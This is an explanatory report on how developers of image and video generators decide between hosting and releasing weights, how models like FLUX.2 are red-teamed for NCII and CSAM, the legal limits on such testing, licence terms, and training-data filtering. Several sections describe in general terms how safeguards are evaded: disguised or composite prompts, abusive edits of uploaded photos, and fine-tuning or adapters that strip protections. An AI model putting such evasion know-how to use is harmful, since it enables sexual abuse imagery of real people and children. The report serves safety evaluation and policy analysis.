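Google, Midjourney, Runway and Kuaishou, the Chinese company behind Kling, sell their leading image or video generators as hosted services. Solaiman classed Google's image generator Imagen as fully closed when it was first released, but customers can now pay to use Google's image and video models. Google widened access to its flagship models without releasing the weights, much as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2.

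OpenAI still gives the most detailed safety case for hosting. In *Sora 2*, the safety report for its second video generator, the company says it first invited a limited number of users. It restricted uploads of lifelike pictures of people, barred all video uploads, and moderated content involving minors more strictly. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) warns that, without safeguards, the greater realism of the company's latest image model could allow more convincing deepfakes, including sexual ones.

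A developer that has always offered its flagship models only as a hosted service reveals little about its motives, because a company worried about abuse and a company protecting its sales would both do this. Developers that release some models openly and withhold others, or that change their policy, reveal more.

### Four explanations and their predictions

Safety, revenue, adoption and government policy could each explain which models developers release openly. Depending on the explanation, we would expect a company to withhold different models and to release them under different conditions.

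| Explanation | Who gives it as a reason | Which models stay hosted | When a withheld model should open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | OpenAI; Black Forest Labs for the timing of releases | Those most useful for abuse | When safeguards in the weights improve, or when an equally capable open model exists |
| Revenue | Black Forest Labs and Alibaba, in part | Those that customers will pay for | When a successor has taken over its sales |
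| Adoption | Stability AI in 2022 and 2023 | Those of companies that already have enough users | When rivals' open models start drawing developers away |
| Government policy | No developer discussed here; a US commission suggests it | Those of companies whose governments discourage release | When the rules or the government's aims change |

**Safety** best explains OpenAI's restrictions on uploads. Blocking pictures of real people makes a video generator less attractive to paying customers, so a company interested only in sales would have little reason to do it. OpenAI's latest safeguards also give it a consistent reason to keep its models hosted on its own servers. The safeguards check the request before generation, then inspect uploads and finished pictures, but they all run on those servers, so improving them would not make the weights any safer to publish.

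The same account does not easily explain why OpenAI still has not released the weights of DALL-E 2. OpenAI removed the most explicit images before training the model, and anyone can now download much better generators, so releasing the weights today would probably add very little risk. A safety policy based on marginal risk would not require withholding them. The company may fear lawsuits or bad publicity, or may see no benefit in releasing an obsolete product.

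Safety does not explain Alibaba's choices well. Alibaba has published Wan-Animate-2, which makes a pictured character perform someone else's movements, and Qwen-Image-2.1, which can combine up to ten reference pictures. Abuse of real people depends on abilities like these, so a developer that based its releases on abuse potential would have examined both models closely first. Alibaba may have done so privately, but its stated policy concerns model sizes and paid access, and includes no safety reason for keeping Wan 3.0 hosted while releasing Wan-Animate-2 openly.

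The need for **revenue** fits the timing much better. Jordamøn reports that Alibaba aims for $100 billion in annual cloud revenue within five years and has pledged to spend $53 billion on AI infrastructure over three. By August 2026, that spending had helped cut its quarterly profit by 75% from a year earlier, according to gen-ai.news. A company under this pressure has good reason to charge for each second of video its best model generates. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has also argued that models on people's own devices complement hosted ones, because developers who start with a free model later need cloud computing for their finished products. This would explain why the company gives away small and specialised models while it stops releasing its flagship models openly.

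The simplest version of the revenue account, in which companies release old models once newer ones are selling, has not fit Wan 2.5 so far. When Atlas Cloud checked, Alibaba had launched three successors to it and made none of the four models downloadable. The account does not fit DALL-E 2 either, which OpenAI has kept closed despite launching newer models. Revenue could still explain these decisions, because an old hosted model can compete with its successor for customers who will accept lower quality for a lower price. A free Wan 2.5, with sound and high definition, might take sales from Wan 3.0.

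Companies seem readier to train a new model for release than to open an old one. Black Forest Labs never published FLUX.2 [pro], but it published a newer, smaller model that it rated more highly. Qwen-Image-2.1 may follow the same pattern. One reason may be that a new model can be small and cheap to run, and the company can release it under whatever licence terms it now prefers.

Developers release models openly to gain **adoption**. In 2022, Stability AI was a newcomer competing with far richer companies, and free weights quickly brought it users and outside developers. Alibaba did the same on a larger scale. By January 2026, its Qwen models had passed a billion downloads on Hugging Face and overtaken Meta's Llama, and outside developers had made 113,000 variations of them. Among the ten open-weight video families that Kamachee and colleagues compared, Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 91%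 of the non-sexual videos they could attribute on a large model-sharing site.

A company that has won this much of the market gains less from giving away its next model, which fits Alibaba's decision to close the Wan flagships. But this reasoning can fit almost any decision, since opening a model can be explained by a company wanting users and closing one by it having enough. The explanation becomes testable only when a rival threatens the company's position. Lightricks did that in August 2026 with LTX-2.5, which offered open weights and sound to developers whom Alibaba had left with Wan 2.2. Atlas Cloud checked nine days later, too soon to show whether Alibaba would respond.

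**Government policy** is the least supported explanation for particular releases. In March 2026, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argued that open Chinese models strengthen China's industrial position by drawing developers into Chinese cloud services. The effect may be real, and the Chinese government may welcome it, but companies under that government have chosen differently. Tencent published HunyuanVideo, ByteDance and Kuaishou offered their flagship models only as hosted services, and Alibaba did both within a year. Western companies are just as divided. Black Forest Labs and Stability AI have published models that OpenAI and Google would probably keep private.

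Policy could still influence decisions by making one option cheaper or riskier than the other. Showing that it decided a release would require evidence that the rules changed and that several companies under those rules then changed what they published. Alibaba's turn towards hosting came with revenue targets, and Jordamøn mentions no new rule that forced it.

Wan 2.5 will be a good test of what drives Alibaba's release decisions. More than 100 developers have supported a public request for the weights, and Alibaba has an easy way to release them. If Alibaba publishes them after it stops selling the model, revenue will look like the main reason for the delay. If it publishes them while Wan 2.5 is still on sale, after developers have started moving to LTX-2.5, that would suggest it is competing for users. Safety would be a more plausible reason for the delay if Alibaba first altered the model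 to resist sexual misuse and published tests showing that the change survived fine-tuning.

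## How is a model tested before its weights are released?

A developer can fix a hosted model after users find a flaw, but it has to find the flaws in an open-weight model before anyone downloads it. The usual method is red teaming, in which testers try to make the model produce prohibited images. Few developers publish what their testers found. Black Forest Labs has published more than most about the tests it commissioned from an outside firm, Cinder, for the five open-weight FLUX.2 models.

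### The FLUX.2 tests

While Black Forest Labs was developing FLUX.2 [dev] and the four [klein] models, Cinder repeatedly tested their checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, and finally the versions proposed for release. Black Forest Labs says the tests used about 3,800 prompts in total, aimed at non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

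Some prompts asked directly for a prohibited picture, while others disguised the request or combined parts that were harmless on their own. In the image-editing tests, Cinder also uploaded pictures and checked whether the model would turn them into abusive ones. Black Forest Labs says in its official description of [klein] 4B Base that outside testers tried text alone, text with one uploaded picture and text with several.

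A diffusion model returns a picture whatever the prompt, so someone has to check which results break the rules. In Cinder's tests, human labellers did this. A picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented, so to identify non-consensual intimate imagery the labellers considered factors including whether the person was undressed and still recognisable from the prompt, the uploaded pictures or general knowledge. For child sexual abuse material, they followed legal definitions and considered age, nudity and other sexual or abusive features.

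The labellers also recorded how a model avoided a violation, for instance by ignoring the request or cropping the picture. Black Forest Labs used these notes to refine its fine-tuning. It also had Cinder run the same evaluation on other companies' open-weight models to estimate how much risk its own releases would add.

According to the company, fine-tuning to prevent abuse reduced violations by 77–98% compared with earlier checkpoints. The five finished models had less than a tenth as many violations as other popular open-weight models, including some that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had developed or funded. Further tests suggested that standard moderation could stop nearly all the remaining violations, though someone running a model at home doesn't have to use it.

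The size of the reduction implies that the models were still vulnerable after Black Forest Labs had filtered sexual pictures out of their training data. Alice, a second outside tester, found the same weakness in early FLUX checkpoints that had not yet had safety fine-tuning. Its experts wrote hundreds of prompts by hand and got the checkpoints to produce sexually explicit pictures and NCII (*Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming*, 2026). Black Forest Labs used the findings in retraining.

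Black Forest Labs had tested its image editor FLUX.1 Kontext in a similar way in 2025. In a model description that NVIDIA hosts, the company reports that outside testers examined 21 checkpoints of the [pro] and [dev] versions, then ran a final test on the versions it planned to release. The company judged both highly resistant to abusive prompts, and [dev] more resistant than similar open-weight models, but gave no rates. It then approved [pro] for release as a hosted model and [dev] as open weights, so the test results don't explain why only [dev]'s weights were released.

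Results are harder to find for FLUX 3 Image Klein, the company's newest open model. Cinder evaluated it too, but the comparisons in Black Forest Labs' launch announcement cover picture quality, size and speed. The FLUX.2 results can't substitute for Image Klein's, because Image Klein is a new model with its own training.

### What the published rates leave out

Black Forest Labs published violation rates only relative to the worst model in the comparison, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. Readers can therefore see how the models compare, but not how often any of them produced a violation. For example, a model with a tenth of Hunyuan's rate would have produced violations on 6% of prompts (228 of 3,800) if Hunyuan's rate was 60%, but on only 1% (38 prompts) if Hunyuan's rate was 10%.

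The range of 77–98% is just as hard to interpret, because the company doesn't say whether the reduction varied between models, between kinds of abuse or both. A 77% reduction leaves 23 of every 100 violations, more than eleven times as many as the two left by a 98% reduction.

Bare failure counts can mislead, which is a reason to publish failure rates together with a description of the test. In *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), the Tech Coalition, an industry body that works against online child abuse, points out that 500 harmful outputs mean something very different in 1,000 attempts than in 10 million. A company that tests more thoroughly will also find more failures, so readers who reward the lowest count may discourage good testing. Black Forest Labs has already published much of the description of its testing.

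In November 2026, Alice reported testing 14 image generators with 1,510 adversarial prompts, which are prompts designed to make them fail. Half of all the outputs were unsafe. Alice also found that a model can refuse many requests and still produce many unsafe images from the rest.

The Tech Coalition also warns that different companies' results may not be comparable, because their tests differ. Cinder reduced this problem by giving every model the same evaluation, but the comparison probably still favoured FLUX.2, because Black Forest Labs had adjusted its models in response to Cinder's earlier findings. Black Forest Labs does not say whether the final test used new prompts. Some rival models could only generate pictures or only edit them, so Cinder tested those on one task instead of two, which makes their overall rates harder to compare with FLUX.2's.

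Black Forest Labs also commissioned the tests and decided which results to publish. The results may still be right, since small choices in the test design are unlikely to produce a more than tenfold difference. But outsiders cannot check the figure without the prompts or the underlying rates, and the company might not have published an unfavourable result.

### A low rate with unlimited attempts

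Someone who runs a model at home can try as often as they like. If every attempt has the same chance p of producing a violation, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one violation in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 2% of attempts produce a violation, the chance of at least one violation in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The 2% is only an example, since the real rates for FLUX.2 are not public. The table compares it with a rate of 0.2%. The times assume four seconds per picture, about how long FLUX 3 Image Klein takes on a high-end home graphics card.

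| Attempts | Time needed | Chance of a violation at 2% per attempt | Chance at 0.2% per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 seconds | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 64% | 10% |
| 500 | 33 minutes | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Making the model ten times safer per attempt therefore delays a determined user by about half an hour. Black Forest Labs reports just under nine seconds per picture on a cheaper card, the RTX 4070, so 500 attempts would take about an hour and a quarter.

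A model with the same violation rate is safer on a hosted service. If each abusive prompt has a 2% chance of producing a violating image and the developer closes an account after five such prompts, the user has only about a 10% chance of getting a violating image. A content filter may also block it.

Real attempts are not independent. A prompt that fails once may fail every time. But a user who finds a prompt that works can reuse it and share it, and the average rate over a fixed list of prompts then no longer describes the risk. A low rate is most useful against people who give up after a few attempts.

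### Testing a model that someone has altered

Cinder tested the FLUX.2 models as Black Forest Labs built them, but people who download a model can change it. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the evaluation could not directly measure how the models behave after hostile fine-tuning or with an adapter. The company expects its safeguards to increase the expertise, data and computing power an abuser would need, but the tests do not show by how much.

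Kamachee and colleagues consider this a serious gap, because fine-tuned versions of open models, rather than the originals, account for much of the misuse. Abusers of a hosted model can usually only enter prompts and upload pictures, so ordinary red teaming imitates the real threat well. For an open-weight model, testers would also need to fine-tune a copy towards prohibited content, using lawful material, and report how much effort it took before the safeguards failed. Users soon start altering a model. Image Klein came with a base version meant for fine-tuning, and software for training adapters supported it from the day of release.

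Kamachee and colleagues looked for evidence of pre-release testing among the ten popular open-weight video model families they had identified on Hugging Face. They read the technical reports and licences and wrote to all ten developers, but received only one brief reply, from CogVideoX's developers.

| Model family | Filtering of sexual training data | Tests for sexual content | NCII in the licence |
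|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | One sentence | No mention | No mention |
| Stable Video Diffusion | No mention | No mention | Two sections |
| HunyuanVideo | No mention | No mention | One point |
| LTX-Video | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| SeedVR2 | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| CogVideoX | Yes, by email, without details | Yes, by email, without details | No mention |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | No mention | No mention | Two points |
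| Stable Virtual Camera | No mention | No mention | Two sections |
| Cosmos | No mention | Red teaming for sexual content and CSAM | One sentence |
| Mochi 1 | No mention | No mention | No mention |

Only the report on Cosmos, a family of models from the chip company NVIDIA, described tests for sexual content. None of the ten developers mentioned testing a fine-tuned version of their model, suppressing sexual content after the main training run or releasing the model in stages. Half prohibited non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) in their licences, which takes much less work than testing for it.

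The survey covered only English-language documents, although several of the developers are Chinese. A developer may also test a model without reporting it. For example, Kamachee and colleagues found no mention of tests for Stability AI's two video models, but in a transparency report covering April 2024 to April 2025, the company stated that it had tested all its generative models for the ability to make CSAM and found problems in none. Practices can also change between versions. The licence for Lightricks' LTX-Video did not mention NCII, while the later LTX-2 licence forbids deepfakes of people who have not consented.

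Stability AI's 0% is the share of models with a problem, not the share of prompts that produced one, and the company did not publish how many prompts it tested. By the formula above, a model with a 3% violation rate has about a 5% chance of producing no violations in 100 independent attempts. A short test that finds no violations therefore can't rule out a rate that would matter to someone with unlimited attempts.

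### The legal limits on testing for CSAM

Stability AI generally tested its models with prompts for adult nudity and sexual activity, instead of prompts for CSAM, as an indicator of what the models might do. Even a safety researcher can break the law by testing directly for CSAM. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) notes that attempting to generate it is unlawful in the United States and several other jurisdictions, regardless of intent or whether the attempt succeeds.

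Legal limits on testing also apply to hosted services. In *Our Approach to Child Safety*, Runway promises to test models thoroughly before release "to the extent legally permissible". The Tech Coalition recommends testing lawful content and scenarios, and preparing in case a lawful test accidentally produces an illegal image. It has created a standard template for reporting such images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, so that investigators can see at once that the report came from a test and has no typical suspect or victim.

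A model that resists prompts for adult sexual pictures may well resist prompts for CSAM too, but testing with lawful substitutes doesn't show that directly. Ana-Maria Cretu, a researcher who studies these safeguards, told CISPA, a German research centre for information security, that the field needs lawful substitutes that better reflect what abusers try to do. She also called on companies to share their test results, since many publicly support child-safety recommendations without revealing which measures they have adopted or how well they work.

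Developers can also work with the police. A British police unit that specialises in online child abuse helped Stability AI test Stable Diffusion 3 before release, and the tests produced no CSAM. Black Forest Labs reports that Cinder's labellers classified some outputs as "potential CSAM", but does not describe the legal arrangements for those tests.

The United Kingdom has changed its law to allow more direct testing. In November 2025, the government announced in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* that ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, as authorised testers. According to a government memorandum on the UK Parliament website, the government made the change because developers could not identify when safeguards failed or verify that their fixes worked. In a House of Lords debate later that month, recorded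 in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the government argued that testers who created illegal images could face prosecution.

The measure is part of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which has received royal assent, according to *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. The Act also creates an offence concerning image generators made for child sexual abuse. The testing provision lets a minister permit organisations to possess such generators for purposes like finding out what the models can do, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. In *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to another peer, Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote that the government also designed the testing defence to cover extreme pornography and NCII.

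Under the Act, only testers authorised by ministers can run these tests. Ministers must grant authorisation through regulations and under strict conditions, so a small company or university group without it still risks prosecution. The Act also does not require developers to test their models. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners thought the government needed to do more.

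### Testing without making pictures

Suriyakumar and colleagues, including researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the child-safety organisation Thorn, propose a method that would avoid much of the legal problem because it never produces a picture. They asked whether they could recognise an adapter trained on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from the way it changes a model's internal calculations.

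The method starts with the ordinary model and attaches the adapter. A program then feeds the model random noise, without a prompt, and runs the usual steps for removing noise. At each step it records the numbers inside selected layers of the model. A normal run would end by converting the model's compressed result into a visible picture, but the program leaves out that stage. It averages the recorded numbers into a kind of fingerprint:

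Φ = (1/m) · Σⱼ (1/T) · Σₜ Hₜ(νⱼ)

Here νⱼ is one of m samples of random noise, T is the number of steps, and Hₜ(νⱼ) is the set of numbers recorded at step t. A simple classifier, trained on fingerprints of adapters whose training material is known, then identifies which kind a new fingerprint most resembles. The researchers chose random noise partly for legal reasons. Searching for the inputs that reveal the most about an adapter might have led them to inputs that would generate CSAM, and a court might treat such a search as intent.

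The researchers first tested the fingerprint method on lawful material, training 1,000 adapters on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography. It separated the two groups well, but a simpler method that reads the adapter's weights directly did too. The researchers then took adapters from a public sharing site and changed superficial features of the weights without changing what the adapters did, as someone might do to avoid detection. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen sexual adapter above a randomly chosen ordinary one, where guessing would score 50%. The simpler method's score fell from 92% to 83%, while the fingerprint method's rose slightly, from 92% to 94%.

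For the main test, authorised organisations gave the researchers access to 126 adapters specialised for CSAM: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for the later SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1 [dev]. The organisations kept the adapters, and the researchers never possessed or generated any CSAM. The method correctly identified all 126. Its false-alarm rate was highest for FLUX.1 [dev], where it wrongly flagged 4.21% of adapters trained on ordinary pictures. This may be partly because the researchers used only four noise samples per adapter for FLUX, compared with 512 for the other two models.

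These samples are small. A method that missed about 15% of such adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 18. False alarms would also add up on a large site. If a site screened 100,000 ordinary FLUX adapters and 100 specialised for CSAM, then at the rates in the study the method would catch all 100 but also flag about 4,200 harmless ones, so only about one flagged adapter in 43 would be a real case. Staff would have to investigate the flagged adapters by other means, since generating pictures to check them would raise the original legal problem again.

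The method also detects only whether someone trained an adapter directly on CSAM, by measuring how the adapter changes a known model. It does not show whether a new model could produce CSAM without an adapter, a problem Suriyakumar and colleagues leave for further research. A hosting site could use the method to screen uploads after a release, but a developer about to publish a model like Image Klein still has to rely on lawful proxies or authorised testers.

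## Which safeguards come with each tier?

Black Forest Labs expects ordinary moderation to stop nearly all the violations that tests still found in the FLUX.2 models. The company runs that moderation on its hosted service, but once it hands over the weights, whoever runs the model has to do the moderation, and the company can only supply tools and set terms of use.

The table shows which safeguards apply to FLUX models in each tier. Black Forest Labs advertises private licenses that give businesses the weights of its image and video models. The column for private licenses is based on the company's terms for businesses that pay to run [dev] on their own machines, so a contract for a more capable model may be stricter or looser.

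| Safeguard | Hosted | Privately licensed weights | Downloadable, restrictive licence | Downloadable, Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and image filters | The company runs them | Customer must filter, or review pictures before sharing | User must filter, or review pictures before sharing | Supplied, but optional |
| Accounts and bans | Account needed; the company can ban users | The company knows the customer and can end the licence | User accepts terms before downloading; a breach ends the licence | None |
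| Logging | Prompts and pictures pass through the company's servers | Usage figures, such as the number of pictures | None | None |
| Reports to child-protection bodies | The company has reporting arrangements | Left to the customer | Left to the user | Left to the user |
| Provenance | Signed metadata on downloaded pictures | As the law requires; the company can impose its own tools | Example watermark in the code; AI label where the law requires one | Example watermark in the code |
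| Licence ban on abuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Takedowns | The company can stop serving the user | The company can order the customer to delete the model | The company can cite a breach of the licence | The company can ask, but has no licence breach to cite |

### On the company's own servers

On hosted FLUX models, filters can check the user's prompt, any picture they upload and the picture the model generates. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein 4B Base* describes a mix of the company's own filters and outside ones, including some from Microsoft and the moderation company Hive.

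As a hypothetical example, suppose 2% of abusive prompts make a model produce a violating picture, and an output filter catches 95% of those pictures. One in 1,000 abusive prompts then succeeds (0.02 × 0.05). If the same filter wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary pictures, a swimwear shop making 300,000 pictures a month loses 3,000. A business might therefore want a looser filter than a safety team would choose.

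Black Forest Labs' *Developer Terms of Service* bind anyone who opens a developer account. But many people use FLUX through another company's app, and the account then belongs to the app's developer. The *FLUX API Service Terms* (2026) therefore require developers to screen what their users submit and to give those users rules at least as strict as Black Forest Labs' own.

Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026) forbids realistic sexual depictions of a real person without "verified, documented, and informed consent". No filter can check for consent, but the policy at least makes the user responsible for having proof.

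Hosting reduces users' privacy. Black Forest Labs' API terms, which apply outside the European Union, give the company a permanent right to use customers' prompts and pictures, including to train its models. Adobe warns users of its generative tools that both software and staff may review their inputs and outputs. The access that lets a service detect abusive uploads also lets it see other users' private pictures, such as family photographs. Some organisations cannot accept that, and Black Forest Labs markets its open weights partly to teams that must keep their data on their own machines.

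Hosting also lets Black Forest Labs report abuse imagery, but the company has nothing to report when someone runs FLUX at home. It has a reporting relationship with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house. In March 2025 it joined the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, which gave it access to specialised tools for preventing the spread of abuse imagery, as IWF (2025) announced.

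### Marking pictures as generated

Black Forest Labs attaches provenance metadata, a short record of where a picture came from, to pictures that people download from its API. The record uses a format called C2PA. The server signs it with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that it is genuine and unaltered.

A downloaded copy of the model could not safely sign pictures in the company's name, because the company would have to give its secret key to everyone who downloaded the model, and any of them could then sign whatever they liked. The company's published code for [klein] instead includes an example watermark that marks the pixels themselves, and links to the C2PA standard for developers who want to sign pictures in their own names. Whoever runs the code decides whether to use either.

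Provenance marks do little to prevent non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), because a sexual picture of a classmate can humiliate her even if everyone knows software made it. The marks are more useful to platforms looking for generated pictures and to investigators who need to know whether a picture is a photograph of a real child being abused. A missing mark doesn't prove that a picture is real, since most open-weight models can produce pictures without one.

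### What paying customers agree to

A business that licenses weights takes over most of the moderation. Black Forest Labs' August 2026 terms for paying [dev] customers in the European Union require them either to filter content or to review pictures for unlawful material before sharing them. The company can also require filters and provenance tools that it chooses, if the demand is reasonable. An earlier version for customers elsewhere, *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2025), did not require these demands to be reasonable.

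A Black Forest Labs customer may build the model into its own app but may not resell it or offer it to other developers through an API. The company can tell the customer to delete the model at any time, even while the customer is still paying for it. This is the closest thing to a recall in any tier with downloadable weights, but it depends on the customer complying.

The usage figures that customers must report are less useful for catching abuse than for billing, because a count of pictures doesn't show what they contain. Customers have to find any abuse themselves, and they must also cover the company's costs if someone sues over their users' pictures.

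Customers can pass these duties on. Invoke, which offers FLUX [dev] in its own image-making service, requires users to cover the costs of claims arising from their prompts and pictures, including claims against Black Forest Labs. Invoke's *Flux [dev] Model Commercial Use Terms* also allow Invoke to suspend users. Because Invoke runs the service and manages their accounts, it can act on abuse that Black Forest Labs would not see.

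### How restrictive licences differ

The free but restrictive licences differ more than their long lists of forbidden uses suggest. The table compares Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, which covers [klein] 9B, with the licences for Lightricks' video model, LTX-2, and Krea's image model, Krea 2. Krea had earlier worked with Black Forest Labs on a version of FLUX.1 (Krea, 2026).

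| Term | FLUX Non-Commercial | LTX-2 | Krea 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free commercial use | No | Annual revenue under $10 million | Annual revenue under $1 million |
| Duty to filter | Yes, or review pictures before sharing | No express duty | Yes, which can include human review |
| Disabling safeguards | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Sexual abuse | Names CSAM and NCII | Forbids exploiting minors, harassment and deepfakes without consent | Forbids unlawful use and refers to a separate policy |
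| AI label | Where the law requires it | On generated content | Where the law or a platform requires it |
| Abuse by the user | Ends the licence automatically | Lets Lightricks end the licence by written notice | Ends the licence automatically |
| The user must then | Stop using the model | Stop, delete all copies and tell anyone who received one | Stop and destroy all copies |

Black Forest Labs describes its restrictive licences as requiring filters, but the text allows users to review pictures before distributing or displaying them instead of using a filter. Someone who never shows a picture to anyone could therefore argue that they need no filter. A separate clause still forbids them from generating NCII or child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

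Lightricks forbids users from disabling any content filter it has built into LTX-2 but doesn't expressly require them to run one. It relies more on requiring anyone who shares LTX-2 or a modified version to bind the next user to the same 20 restrictions. Krea has the strictest filter rules, requiring "reasonable and appropriate" measures in any deployment and giving examples of suitable software. Kamachee and colleagues found that Tencent and Stability AI also forbid NCII in the licences for their video models.

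### Who could enforce these terms?

A licence is an agreement between the developer and the user, so only the developer can enforce it. The FLUX licence expressly gives no rights to anyone else. If a man uses [klein] 9B to turn a colleague's holiday photograph into a sexual picture, he has broken his agreement with Black Forest Labs, but the colleague can't sue him under it. She would have to rely on laws such as those against intimate-image abuse.

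The developer may never learn that the user did it. His licence ends automatically, but the file on his computer still works. Lightricks would have to identify him before it could send the written notice that ends its licence, and would then have to take any dispute to arbitration in New York.

Lightricks' agreement sets a penalty for unpaid fees but none for deepfakes. To recover damages over a deepfake, Lightricks would have to show its own losses, even though most of the harm would fall on the person depicted.

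Enforcement is more realistic against a business. A website that sold undressed pictures of real people made with [klein] 9B would breach both the ban on NCII and the ban on commercial use. It would also have a web host, and probably a payment provider, that Black Forest Labs could complain to. The company says it sends takedown requests to websites, services and businesses that misuse its models, and escalates them if necessary. It also says it may ban users and developers who violate its policies.

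The company does not say how many requests it has sent or how many succeeded, and it mentions no lawsuits. There seems to be no public case of a developer suing someone for making sexual images with its open weights. Licence terms have not prevented widespread use of this kind. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found widely downloaded deepfake models built on both Stable Diffusion and FLUX.

### Why ship a filter that people can ignore?

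A content filter released with an open model is separate from the weights, so it restrains only people who are willing to use it. Someone who downloads the model to make abusive pictures won't be. Casper and colleagues still consider such filters very valuable to release with a model.

Many people use open-weight models through a website or app instead of downloading the weights, and the company running it usually has good reasons to block illegal pictures. If the developer supplies a filter with the model, a small company doesn't have to build its own or go without. The app's users can't switch the filter off, so for them the open-weight model has much the same protection as a hosted one.

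NVIDIA, for example, offers [klein] 4B through its own service. NVIDIA's *flux 2 klein 4b* tells users to add content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls, and points them to a guardrail program NVIDIA developed for its Cosmos models. The Apache 2.0 license does not require NVIDIA to do any of this.

A company that supplies the computing power for an image generator can also filter requests. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes how OctoML, the provider for the model-sharing site Civitai's image generator, began blocking requests for nudity. The filter worked in 404 Media's test, but Civitai told users it was looking for another provider to handle the requests OctoML refused. A provider's filter protects people only while its customers stay, and open weights make it easier to leave because any provider can run the same model.

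### The freest licence on the smallest model

The FLUX.2 models with the fewest legal restrictions are also the easiest to run at home. [dev] users must filter or review pictures, but Black Forest Labs only encourages [klein] 4B users to do so. [klein] 4B Base needs about 13 gigabytes of graphics memory, which some home graphics cards have, while the weights of [dev] alone take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The Hugging Face page for [klein] 4B Base shows about 229,000 downloads in a month.

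The page also lists prohibited uses, including NCII and the exploitation of minors, but states that nothing on it modifies the licence. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that model cards like this one are not enforceable contracts. The company's Usage Policy is worded to cover anyone who uses any FLUX model, but it may not bind people who obtained [klein] 4B under Apache 2.0, since that licence already permits them to use it. Making CSAM with the model is a crime regardless of the licence.

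A developer's smallest model does not always have the freest licence. Alibaba released its 20-billion-parameter Qwen-Image under Apache 2.0 but later restricted the much smaller Qwen-Image-2.1 to research. Black Forest Labs' newest small model, FLUX 3 Image Klein, can run on less memory than [klein] 4B Base, but the company sells commercial licences for it, which suggests that it is not free for every business.

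Black Forest Labs answers the concern about small models by pointing to Cinder's tests, in which the [klein] models had the fewest violations. The company considers this important because people are most likely to run these models on their own computers. The answer is partly convincing for home users, since a stricter licence would have done little to stop a determined abuser, while resistance trained into the weights stays in every copy until someone alters it. But Cinder tested the models as released, not after fine-tuning, and the company recommends the Base version specifically for fine-tuning.

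The answer is weaker for businesses, because a licence can influence what they do. By choosing Apache 2.0, Black Forest Labs gave up the right to demand a filter from every company that builds on [klein] 4B, or to end the licence of one that sells abusive pictures. It could have kept both rights and still let small firms use the model for free, as Krea did five months later. Fewer developers would have adopted the model, since they already know Apache 2.0 and can use a model released under it without checking their revenue or asking a lawyer what counts as a reasonable filter.

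## How well do safeguards inside the weights hold?

Someone who downloads FLUX.2 [klein] 4B can leave out the content filter and ignore the list of prohibited uses, but the weights still reflect the choices Black Forest Labs made in training. A developer can build protection into the weights before or after the main training run. Data filtering removes sexual or illegal pictures from the training set beforehand. Concept suppression, done afterward, trains the model to fail to produce chosen content. FLUX.2 had both, and suppression accounts for the 77–98% reduction in violations that Black Forest Labs (2026) reported.

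### Filtering the training pictures

To filter out sexual pictures, a developer uses a classifier to score how likely each picture in the training set is to be sexual. The developer then deletes every picture that scores above a chosen cut-off and trains the model on the rest. A strict cut-off catches more sexual pictures but also deletes some paintings, beach photographs and medical images.

Training sets are so large that even a good classifier misses many pictures. Some child-safety groups want developers to remove pictures of children from any training set that also contains adult sexual content. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 ways of finding pictures of children. The best method found 93.9% of them, but it removed 27% of all the pictures in a set where only about 7% showed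 a child, so most of the pictures it removed did not show one. In a set of two billion pictures with the same share of children, it would still miss about 8.5 million pictures of children.

Even filtering every unlawful picture out of the training data would not be enough, because image models can combine things they learned separately. A model trained on pictures of giraffes and spacesuits can draw a giraffe in a spacesuit. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult sexual content may likewise be able to produce CSAM, even if its training data contained none. A developer therefore also has to remove either the pictures of children or the adult sexual content, though both are lawful. A model needs even less from its training data to produce NCII, because the user can supply a photograph of the person's face.

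Each choice of what to remove from the training data has a drawback. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model whose developers had deleted every picture of a person. Nobody could get it to draw people, which made it safe but useless for most purposes. Removing only pictures of children has subtler effects. In *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026), a filtered model prompted for a "mother" left out the baby, as expected, but also drew a noticeably older woman. One of the filtered models was also worse at drawing playgrounds. Stability AI and OpenAI have instead removed sexual pictures, which leaves pictures of children in the data but relies on a classifier to detect something people find hard to define.

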